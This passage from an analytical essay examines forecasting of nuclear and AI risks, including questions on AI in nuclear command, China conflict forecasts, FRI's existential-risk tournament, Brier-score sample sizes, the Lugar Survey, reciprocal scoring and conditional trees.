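| China abandons "no first use" | Official statement that stands for a week, or a deliberate first strike | 5% |
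| Chinese nuclear test | Sufficient evidence, normally as judged by the Arms Control Association | 8% |

Some of these are only loosely connected to AI in nuclear systems. IST included naval vehicles because fielding them might show that a military was open to AI, but a boat that a sailor steers by remote control also counts. Israel has had one in service since 2005 that can carry a remote-controlled gun, which the forecasters took as evidence that technology was not the obstacle. They expected China to be slightly behind the United States at sea, because its military usually adopts new technology later. They expected China to be ahead in NC3, because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems to replace.

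The definitions also leave a gap, because a mistaken launch after a faulty warning, one of the main accidents people fear from AI in NC3, might not count under any of the nine questions. China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and a Chinese first strike would count as abandoning that pledge unless strong evidence showed that the strike was not deliberate. The project borrowed a definition of a deliberate strike as one that a government orders on accurate information, so a launch after a false alarm would not count as abandoning the pledge, given good enough evidence of the error. It would not count as a test either, because the test question excludes lethal attacks.

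### The tension forecasts and the Galwan problem

"Kinetic action" is a military term for the use of force. The forecasters started from China's past border fighting with India and its other territorial wars, then adjusted for recent events. Several expected China to try to take Taiwanese territory eventually but were unsure it would do so within five years, since it still had to build up its navy and depended on exports to the West. They thought the Kinmen Islands, which Taiwan governs, might be vulnerable sooner. Some thought Russia's failures in Ukraine might discourage a Chinese invasion, while others thought Chinese leaders might be as overconfident as Russia's had been.

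For the air or sea incident, forecasters weighed growing military activity in the South China Sea against the growing use of drones. Only incidents with military casualties would count, so shooting down a drone would not, however serious the resulting crisis, and neither would civilian deaths. The 19% forecast therefore probably understates the chance of a dangerous confrontation.

The forecasters struggled to classify the 2020 Galwan Valley clash, which shows that criteria can fail even when they contain a number and a date. If reports of deaths conflicted, Metaculus would judge how reliable each report was, but at Galwan the doubt was about where the troops had been.

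Including one ambiguous case, such as the Galwan clash, can change a base rate a great deal. Suppose no other clash in the thirty years before the forecast met the criteria. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k events in n periods. With six five-year periods, leaving Galwan out gives 1/8, or 12.5%, and including it doubles the estimate to 2/8, or 25%.

Metaculus could not confidently resolve the question if a similar clash happened in 2027. The question would be easier to resolve if it dropped the requirement that Chinese troops cross a line and asked only whether fighting between Chinese forces and another government's forces in contested territory kills at least five people. That version would no longer identify an aggressor, but reporters and governments can usually establish deaths more easily than troop positions on a mountainside.

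### Forecasting a secret

The NC3 question has two deadlines. The integration must happen by January 2028, and credible public reporting must confirm it by January 2038. IST and Metaculus allowed the extra ten years because governments rarely announce changes to their nuclear command systems. The forecast is therefore a product:

P(question resolves yes) = P(integration) × P(public evidence, given integration)

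Wehsener and colleagues give one forecaster's figures for both parts. The last row of the table follows from the other rows by Bayes' rule, assuming that nobody falsely reports an integration.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Integration by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Public evidence by 2038, if integrated | 35% | 15% |
| Question resolves yes | 21% | 10.5% |
| Integration happened, if the question resolves no | 49% | 66% |

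This forecaster thought China was more likely to integrate neural networks but gave it half the US figure, because Chinese secrets are less likely to come out. The group's medians have the same order, 20% for the United States and 15% for China, although the forecasters also thought China was more likely to integrate the technology. A policymaker who saw only the medians would conclude the opposite. The medians also combine the chance of integration with the chance that it becomes public, so 20% could mean that integration is unlikely, or that it is almost certain but has a one-in-five chance of becoming public.

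If the question resolves no in 2038, this forecaster's probability that China has integrated a neural network would fall only from 70% to 66%. The question can also give a better score to a forecaster who is wrong about China. A second forecaster might think that China has a 2% chance of integrating a neural network and that any integration would become public. If China integrates one and keeps it secret, the question resolves no, and the second forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0004 while the first gets 0.011 (lower is better).

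Publishing both parts of every forecast would have prevented the misreading, but not the scoring problem. Another option is to ask about something that cannot be secret. Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021) concerned whether a public statement of US policy would reserve decisions to use nuclear weapons for humans. The 41 forecasters gave this a 78% chance, and it resolved yes in October 2022. Such a question can be scored cleanly, but the answer shows only what a government has declared about its command system, which may differ from how the system works.

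### What is publicly known by December 2026

Four years later, public reporting does not seem to meet the NC3 criteria for either country, but it leaves little doubt that AI is entering systems close to nuclear command.

The American evidence is more specific. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), based on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes the United States as already using AI at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres for early warning. This older kind of AI follows rules written by programmers. It does not qualify because it is not a neural network, which learns patterns from examples. The federation thought the government was probably also exploring machine learning, but much of the American system was too old to support modern AI. This supports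 the forecasters' argument that old systems would slow the United States down.

The nearest candidate is missile-warning software. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The program classifies objects as missiles or non-missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. To resolve the question using this program, Metaculus would need evidence that it uses a neural network and has become an essential part of a working NC3 system. Metaculus would also have to decide that telling missiles from other objects counts as "de-noising", the nearest function on the project's list.

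Other American work, on cybersecurity and missile maintenance, is not among the listed functions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mention continuing work on cybersecurity for NC3. The Air Force wants an AI tool for the scattered maintenance records of its Minuteman III missiles, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*.

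The question's list of qualifying uses now looks too narrow. IST and Metaculus published it two months before the release of ChatGPT, and it covers planning and optimising missile trajectories, choosing and ranking targets, and cleaning up or protecting signals. It does not include summarising, although a language model that summarised incoming warnings for a commander would be a neural network near the centre of NC3. Participants in the federation's workshop placed decision support among the higher-risk uses. The question could therefore resolve no even if the United States adopted AI in one of the ways that most worry specialists.

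For China, the evidence is mostly indirect. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, and relied heavily on technical, media and industry reports because official positions were unclear. It found that AI enhances Chinese military command, surveillance and reconnaissance, but those functions also serve conventional forces. An IST follow-up by Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, expected China to add AI to early warning partly because its military fears an undetected stealth attack, but that fear does not show that China has done so.

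This difference in evidence fits the forecaster's 35% and 15%. Outsiders can name a US contractor and describe what its software measures, but they mostly infer China's use of AI from doctrine and technical journals. Even so, Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both governments as opaque about AI's role in NC3.

Some recent statements go further. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI is beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. Neither identifies a neural network performing a listed function, so both are weak evidence for resolving the question as yes. Kimball wants military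 officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations. Such reports would reduce the risk of misjudgment between rivals and make forecasts like these much easier to score.

### The alleged Chinese test

The nuclear test question has the same problem. The forecasters generally thought that the true chance of a Chinese test was above 8% but that the public would probably not find out about one. IST and Metaculus described allowing extra years for evidence to emerge on the NC3 question, but not on this one.

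In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear explosion near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. According to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded two small tremors 12 seconds apart that day. An underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce that pattern, but so can ordinary earthquakes. A Washington Post opinion piece, *Reports of nuclear tests in China show Trump is right to act*, quotes a US official accusing China of "decoupling", a method of hiding an explosion from seismic monitors. In November 2025, after President Trump made a similar claim, China had denied conducting nuclear tests.

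The accusation cannot resolve the question, because the alleged test came two years before the forecast, but it does affect how to read the 8%. The accusation became public more than five and a half years after the alleged test. With a similar delay, news of any test since mid-2022 would come after the January 2028 deadline. The US government also had an interest in making the accusation. Cadell reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse* that a US official cited covert Chinese and Russian tests as a reason to restart American testing. If the US government made the same accusation about a test in 2024, the Arms Control Association would have to decide whether that government's word and an ambiguous seismic record were sufficient evidence.

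The forecasters may also have underrated China's reasons to test nuclear weapons. They thought computer simulations left little need for tests, but developing new warheads gives a country more reason to test than maintaining old ones does. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, argues that China may want new low-yield warheads for regional missiles and that its hypersonic weapons might need much smaller designs.

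None of the nine forecasts can resolve as "no" before January 2028, though an event can resolve one as "yes" earlier. The median dates for naval vehicles have both passed, but this does not refute the forecasts, because the Pro Forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would take until November 2027 or later and a 29% chance that China would take until after January 2028. The percentages for the other events also need adjusting for the time elapsed. If the risk is steady and nothing has yet met the criteria, the 27% for Chinese kinetic action falls to about 6% for the remaining 13 months, and the 19% for an air or sea incident to about 4%.

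### Linking questions in pairs

IST had looked for trends that would have to come together, but the forecasters estimated each one separately. Five months later Metaculus released a tool for linking such forecasts. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that each pair has a parent question and a child question. Forecasters estimate the child's probability twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no. When the parent resolves, Metaculus scores the branch that matches the outcome and annuls the other.

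Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran until the end of 2024, included a pair of forecasts on whether the United States and China would sign an AI treaty. One was conditional on the United States banning the video app TikTok or forcing its sale, and the other on it doing neither. Eleven forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance with a ban or forced sale and a 5% chance without one. The TikTok question resolved yes and there was no treaty, so Metaculus scored the 1% forecast and annulled the 5% forecast.

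The 1% forecast had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, but almost anyone would have predicted that no treaty would follow. The more interesting claim was that a ban would make a treaty five times less likely. The result does not test this claim, because a ban either happens or doesn't, so only one of the two conditional forecasts can be scored. The difference between them may also be noise, since there were only eleven forecasters and both probabilities were very small.

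Annulment is a bigger problem when the parent event is rare. Metaculus' *If the U.S. detonates a nuclear weapon offensively as a first use* (2024) is about whether China would renounce its no-first-use policy before such a detonation, and 23 forecasters put the chance at 75%. If the United States does not use a nuclear weapon first by 2035, their forecasts will not be scored. Forecasters who expect this have little reason to work hard on their answers.

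Even before any question resolves, conditional pairs show whether forecasters think two events are connected. One by the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) links a US declaration that it would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan with China having 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030. The two branches stood at 60% and 58%, so forecasters evidently thought that knowing about one event would barely help them predict the other.

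The 2022 forecasts do not contain this information. Take the 27% for Chinese kinetic action and the 19% for a US–China incident. If the events are unrelated, the chance of both is about 5%. If every incident would come with kinetic action, it is 19%. The forecasts fit either case. They also fit a 50% chance of an incident given kinetic action, as long as the chance without it is about 7.5%:

0.50 × 0.27 + 0.075 × 0.73 ≈ 0.19

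In that case kinetic action would multiply the overall risk of an incident by about 2.6, and preventing a clash over Taiwan or the Indian border might also do a good deal to prevent a US–China incident. If the events are unrelated, preventing such a clash would not have this added benefit. A government needs to know which is closer to the truth when deciding where to focus its diplomatic effort.

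The more serious omission is that none of the nine forecasts addresses where AI in NC3 could make a clear difference to the escalation or management of a conflict, although this was one of the project's framing questions. Specialists disagree even about the direction of the effect. Agahi argues that AI could help operators rule out false alarms. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that it could shorten the time leaders take to decide, and that people trust machines too readily. In the exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for their 2023 follow-up, however, players discounted advice from AI tools and trusted human sources more. A pair of conditional forecasts would have shown which view the Pro Forecasters found more convincing, and how much they thought it mattered.

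Secrecy would have made that pair hard to write. If the parent is the integration of a neural network into NC3, nobody may know which branch to score until 2038 or later. The parent would have to be a public event, such as an official announcement or an agreement between the two governments. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. If IST and Metaculus had paired such an agreement with the air or sea incident in 2022, the "yes" branch would now be awaiting its result. The difference between the forecasts in the two branches would also have shown in advance how much safer forecasters expected the agreement to make the two countries, or at least how much safer they would judge them to be on learning of it.

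### The missing forecasts of confidence-building measures

IST and Metaculus originally set out to judge whether confidence-building measures would succeed, and they planned further forecasts and a set of recommendations. IST does not appear to have published any forecasts of the measures.

In their 2023 follow-up, sponsored by the US State Department, Wehsener and colleagues ranked possible measures by how much effort and international cooperation each would take. For crisis communication, the scale runs from an ambassador sending a WhatsApp message about an incident to a US president using a hotline with Russia and China. The ranking does not include estimates of whether governments would adopt a measure or how much it would reduce the danger. Williams and colleagues later addressed a related proposal for a moratorium on high-risk AI in NC3.

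On a later Metaculus question, *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China...* (2025), 100 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the two countries would step up their talks on reducing nuclear risk that year. The question concerned the amount of diplomacy, so even a correct forecast would not show whether the talks made war less likely.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) continued its work on AI and NC3 in April 2025 with a workshop for more than 60 officials, technical experts and others. They discussed four imagined futures, ranging from a world of careful international rules to an uncontrolled arms race. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, the workshop guide, explains that the scenarios were hypothetical "to avoid classification constraints" on what people could say. The scenarios had no probabilities attached, but participants had to list the eight to ten decisions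 or events that would lead to each world by 2030. IST used the same backward reasoning in 2022, and many of the events on such lists could become forecasting questions with dates and criteria.

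## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the scoring of rare events

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people about risks over the rest of the century in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Philip Tetlock runs FRI with the economist Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, and the tournament's 172 questions covered nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, pandemics and climate change. IST and Metaculus were finishing their own forecasts at the time, which looked about five years ahead.

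Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that earlier estimates of these dangers were scattered. He had found one philosopher's personal table of risks, a survey that people filled in quickly at a conference, and a few think-tank reports. Scouras reviews the estimates for nuclear war in *Framing the Questions* and finds that they also differ widely. Authors often meant different things when they named the same risk, so FRI spent about six months writing definitions.

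### Four months of persuasion

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Between June and October they went through four stages, first forecasting alone and then trying to change each other's minds in team discussions. Each team wrote up its main arguments. FRI offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

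Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details of the question had faded from memory, and feeling no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Attrition may also have contributed, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

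More discussion might not have helped much. In a later FRI project on AI risk, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. Karger thought they understood each other's arguments by the end, but their forecasts barely converged.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a major cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only 13 of the experts were nuclear specialists.

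### The nuclear forecasts

FRI defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. A smaller group also forecast whether a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people. The table gives the medians from the last stage, along with results from a separate survey of college graduates.

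| Group | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Use killing over 1,000 by end of 2024 | Same by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 4% | 0.074% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Nuclear experts | 1% | 8% | 0.55% | 2% | 4.5% |
| General existential-risk experts | 1% | 7.24% | 0.7% | 3.3% | 9% |
| Other experts | 1.4% | 8% | 0.19% | 2.1% | 6% |
| College graduates | 4% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 7% |

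The nuclear experts' median forecast was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but more than seven times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, about one in 54 for the superforecasters and one in 15 for the experts. FRI suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

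Many forecasters thought it would be hard to kill a tenth of humanity without a very large attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter. Extinction would be harder still, because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Nobody has tested the climate models on a real nuclear war. One team also remarked that much of the research came from people who had campaigned for arms control, though it could not tell whether the campaigning or the alarming results had come first.

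They also disagreed about the base rate. Most took it to be zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some who started from zero applied the rule of three: if an event has not happened in n trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n. For 77 years, that gives an upper limit of 3.9% a year, which is far too high to be useful. One team found that the choice of base rate could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

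Participants were divided on whether the war in Ukraine had made the next two years unusually dangerous. The superforecasters' medians slightly support the view that it had, with a risk of lethal use of about 0.7% a year until the end of 2024 and about 0.4% a year after that. Their 1.5% by the end of 2024 is still far below the 16% that Samotsvety gave in October 2022 for Russian use in Ukraine within a year. A battlefield strike could fall short of the tournament's threshold of 1,000 deaths, but the two figures would agree only if fewer than one use in ten reached it. Some participants may also have made their last forecasts before the crisis that autumn.

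Superforecasters expected more nuclear weapons in military stockpiles and more nuclear-armed states than the experts did, but a lower risk of nuclear use. The difference on use is very weak evidence, because only four nuclear experts answered that question and the medians for 2030 were 4% for superforecasters and 4.5% for experts. The gap on catastrophe is more believable, since the other experts also gave about 8%.

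The small percentages should not be taken too literally. Karger pointed out that most forecasting research concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%, and said that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities well. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect, but FRI had not checked.

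### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and FRI scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields did almost equally well. Excluding college graduates, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. College graduates did far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants.

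Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Combining the participants' forecasts into a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

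Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, despite large errors in opposite directions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
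| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, and here the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

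The nuclear questions due by then included the world's stock of warheads at the end of 2024 and whether a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by that date. No such attack happened. On the simple Brier scale, where lower is better, the superforecasters' 1.5% scores 0.0002, the nuclear experts' 2% 0.0004 and the existential-risk experts' 3.3% 0.0011. A forecast of 0%, made without any analysis, would have scored 0, which is better than all three groups.

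### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance of some event is 1%, one forecaster says 1% and another says 5%. If the event does not happen, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by 0.0024. If it does happen, that forecaster's score is better by 0.0776. On average the 1% forecaster therefore leads by

0.99 × 0.0024 − 0.01 × 0.0776 = 0.0016

This lead is small compared with how much the gap varies from question to question, which has a standard deviation of about 0.008. Averaging over n independent questions shrinks the variation to 0.008/√n, the standard error. A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors:

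0.0016 = 2 × 0.008 / √n, so n ≈ 100

Log scores do not reduce the number of questions needed, because the same calculation for them gives about 176. Even with 100 questions, the two forecasters tie if three of the events occur, which happens about 6% of the time. If four or more occur, which happens about 2% of the time, the 5% forecaster scores better despite being wrong by a factor of five.

The number of questions grows quickly as the event gets rarer or the forecasts get closer together.

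| True chance, and the better forecast | Worse forecast | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 |
| 1% | 5% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 999 |
| 4% | 8% | 384 |

The last row uses the tournament's medians for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and assumes the superforecasters are right. Each of the 384 questions in that row would have to cover 78 years. Asking about many countries or scenarios at once does not solve this problem, because the questions would not be separate tests, just as the Metaculus panel's 2022 questions were not.

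It also helps to work out how far a single result should change a reader's mind. If an event with a disputed chance of 1% or 5% does not happen, the odds shift towards the 1% forecaster by

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

A reader who had thought the two forecasters equally credible would now favour the first by 51 to 49. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 73 non-events in a row. A single event would shift the odds fivefold towards the second forecaster, cancelling the effect of 39 non-events.

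For the two groups' forecasts of lethal nuclear use by the end of 2024, the odds shift by a factor of only 0.985/0.98, or 1.005. The same question for 2030 will be nearly as uninformative whatever happens. Even if a nuclear weapon kills thousands of people before then, the odds will move towards the experts by a factor of only 4.5/4, or about 1.13. The Mathematical Olympiad result shifted the odds towards the AI experts by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, equivalent to more than thirty shifts of 1.04.

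### The Lugar Survey

The same arithmetic applies to a well-known older survey, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 security experts in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. He asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The median answer was 20% and the mean was 29.2%. For an attack within five years, the median was 10%, but nine of the 82 who answered said at least 50% and six said zero or close to it.

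The decade passed without a nuclear attack, but that is only weak evidence that the experts were alarmist. In December 2009 Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to hold up. This is mistaken for nuclear attack, because a 10% risk means that nothing happens nine times out of ten. Over the full decade, the lack of an attack favours a forecast of 1% over one of 20% by a factor of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A reader who at first considered the two forecasts equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about 55 to 45.

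The survey's questions about proliferation are a much better test, though people quote them less often. The median expert expected four new nuclear-armed states within ten years and six within twenty. The only new one since then is North Korea, which claimed to have weapons in February 2005, while the survey was under way. Of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question, 69 expected at least two, as did 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question. Nearly the whole panel was wrong in the same direction on a question close to its members' expertise. This is a reason for caution about the attack estimates too, although an expert could overestimate the spread of weapons and still be right about the danger of terrorism.

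The experts' record on other weapons is mixed. They thought a radiological attack, or "dirty bomb", was the most likely, with a median probability of 40% over ten years, but none occurred. They gave a major chemical attack an average probability of 30.5%, and the sarin attack near Damascus that killed hundreds of people in August 2013 probably counts as one.

Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, collected other writers' accounts of the Lugar survey, some of which were badly wrong. One headline gave a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act within a decade, but the survey's 70% was for an attack with any weapon of mass destruction. A paper on terror warnings misreported the risk of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world as the risk of one on the United States.

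Baxter and colleagues also include Carl Bialik's objection, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005, that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them prominence and funding. Bialik added that politicians commission such surveys to raise awareness. Lugar had co-founded the main US programme for securing Soviet weapons, and he chose experts whose opinions he respected. The proliferation answers are consistent with Bialik's objection, but honest experts would have made the same mistake if they had all expected Iran's and North Korea's programmes to set off further proliferation.

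Scoring the experts individually might help to separate these explanations, but when a group of researchers asked Lugar's office for the anonymous individual answers, it refused on privacy grounds. As a result, nobody outside the office can tell whether the few experts who were right about proliferation also gave lower probabilities of an attack.

### Using short-term questions instead

Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100, one alternative is to score the same people on questions that resolve soon and trust the accurate ones more. FRI designed the tournament partly to test this, and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter, so weighting people by their short-term record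 would not favour either side.

Short-term skill may still be relevant to long-term forecasts. The 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and many of them rewarded people for expecting little change. Someone who assumes that the world will stay much as it is can do well on those questions but could underestimate the risk of a war with few precedents. When the next large set of questions resolves in 2030, FRI can check whether people who were accurate over eight years hold different views of the long-term risks.

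### Predicting what other forecasters will say

A second substitute for the missing outcome is other people's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Williams and colleagues later used for 2045, the organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into separate teams. They pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argues that tournaments on such risks need such measures because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly.

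Reciprocal scoring is meant to lead people who cannot talk to the other team to decide that the truth is the best guess at that team's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning a choice that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But other answers can also be Schelling points. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. The 500 million answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the careful modelling and that anyone else who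 does it will reach the same figure.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Each forecaster cares somewhat about being right, with weight α, and somewhat about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. The best forecast is then

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess at the others' average is the same as their best guess at the truth, so they can expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

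The main experiment supports this for ordinary questions. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They told one group that prizes would go to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, and another that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. A third group knew that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the first two groups scored −0.53 and −0.52, and the random-prize group scored −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes.

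All ten questions were about familiar quantities a few weeks ahead, with plenty of recent data. A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong track records estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from Covid. The teams did not communicate but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but deaths that year had passed 316,000 by the end of September. Scoring the forecasters on agreement gave them no warning of these errors.

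A fair objection is that the method rewards people for predicting each other's opinions. Karger and colleagues' model assumes that everyone's evidence is centred on the truth. If the available evidence instead leads everyone to a figure three times too high, each forecaster's own estimate still matches what they expect from the others, so they all report the inflated figure and collect the prize. Nuclear specialists share much of their evidence, and the Lugar Survey shows that such a panel can be almost unanimous and wrong.

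The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This helps when the fact is in an untranslated newspaper article, but not when it is secret. For example, a former official who knew of a classified false alarm would still score best by forecasting as if it had never happened.

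In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. A 15% difference matters little when estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary by a factor of ten, but forecasters whose views are far from the median probably have a stronger incentive to misreport them.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Supporters of reciprocal scoring could take this as a reason to believe the lower numbers, but someone with a typical view can predict the median well just by assuming that other people agree, and superforecasters, who gave lower estimates, made up just over half of the participants. Accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers showed no link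 to low estimates. For now, neither kind of score gives much reason to prefer the superforecasters' 4% to the nuclear experts' 8%.

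## The conditional trees study: finding the questions that would change minds

Forecasters can say which nearer events would change their estimates for 2100, even though those estimates can't be scored yet. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recounts that Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs of which imagined future was coming. Choosing these questions is difficult. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, tend to accumulate questions that people enjoy forecasting. In 2023 their most popular AI questions included whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster by 2028 and whether AI could make a full-length film from a written prompt. Forecasters would learn little about the chance of a catastrophe from either answer.

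In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at FRI tested a way to find more useful questions. Their "ultimate question" was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction again meaning a world population below 5,000. FRI later used expert interviews to look for nuclear cruxes as well.

### From an interview to a tree

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and their own contacts. Of the 21 experts, 13 put the risk of extinction from AI above 10%, whereas the median expert in FRI's tournament had said 3%. The researchers included the superforecasters partly to represent people who thought the risk was low.

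Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer explained what a conditional tree is, then asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The interviewee then brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise this probability the most. Any event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's judgment. Interviewees picked their best event, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They then did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. This produced a personal conditional tree, a sequence of dated events with the factor by which each one changes the risk. Anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions would get $1,000.

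A team of FRI researchers that included the interviewers wrote the resolution criteria, and whoever had done the interview had the final say. They drafted several versions of each question, looked for cases where a version would give the wrong answer, and adjusted thresholds that made the outcome almost certain. One expert, for example, had suggested "countries incorporating AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process". The finished question resolves yes if any of three things happens by 2030:

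- an official of a nuclear-armed state says that it has put AI into its nuclear control system or plans to;
- an official blames an AI system for a nuclear malfunction or launch;
- AI becomes a main worry of mainstream nuclear specialists while US government spending on AI reaches 0.1% of GDP.

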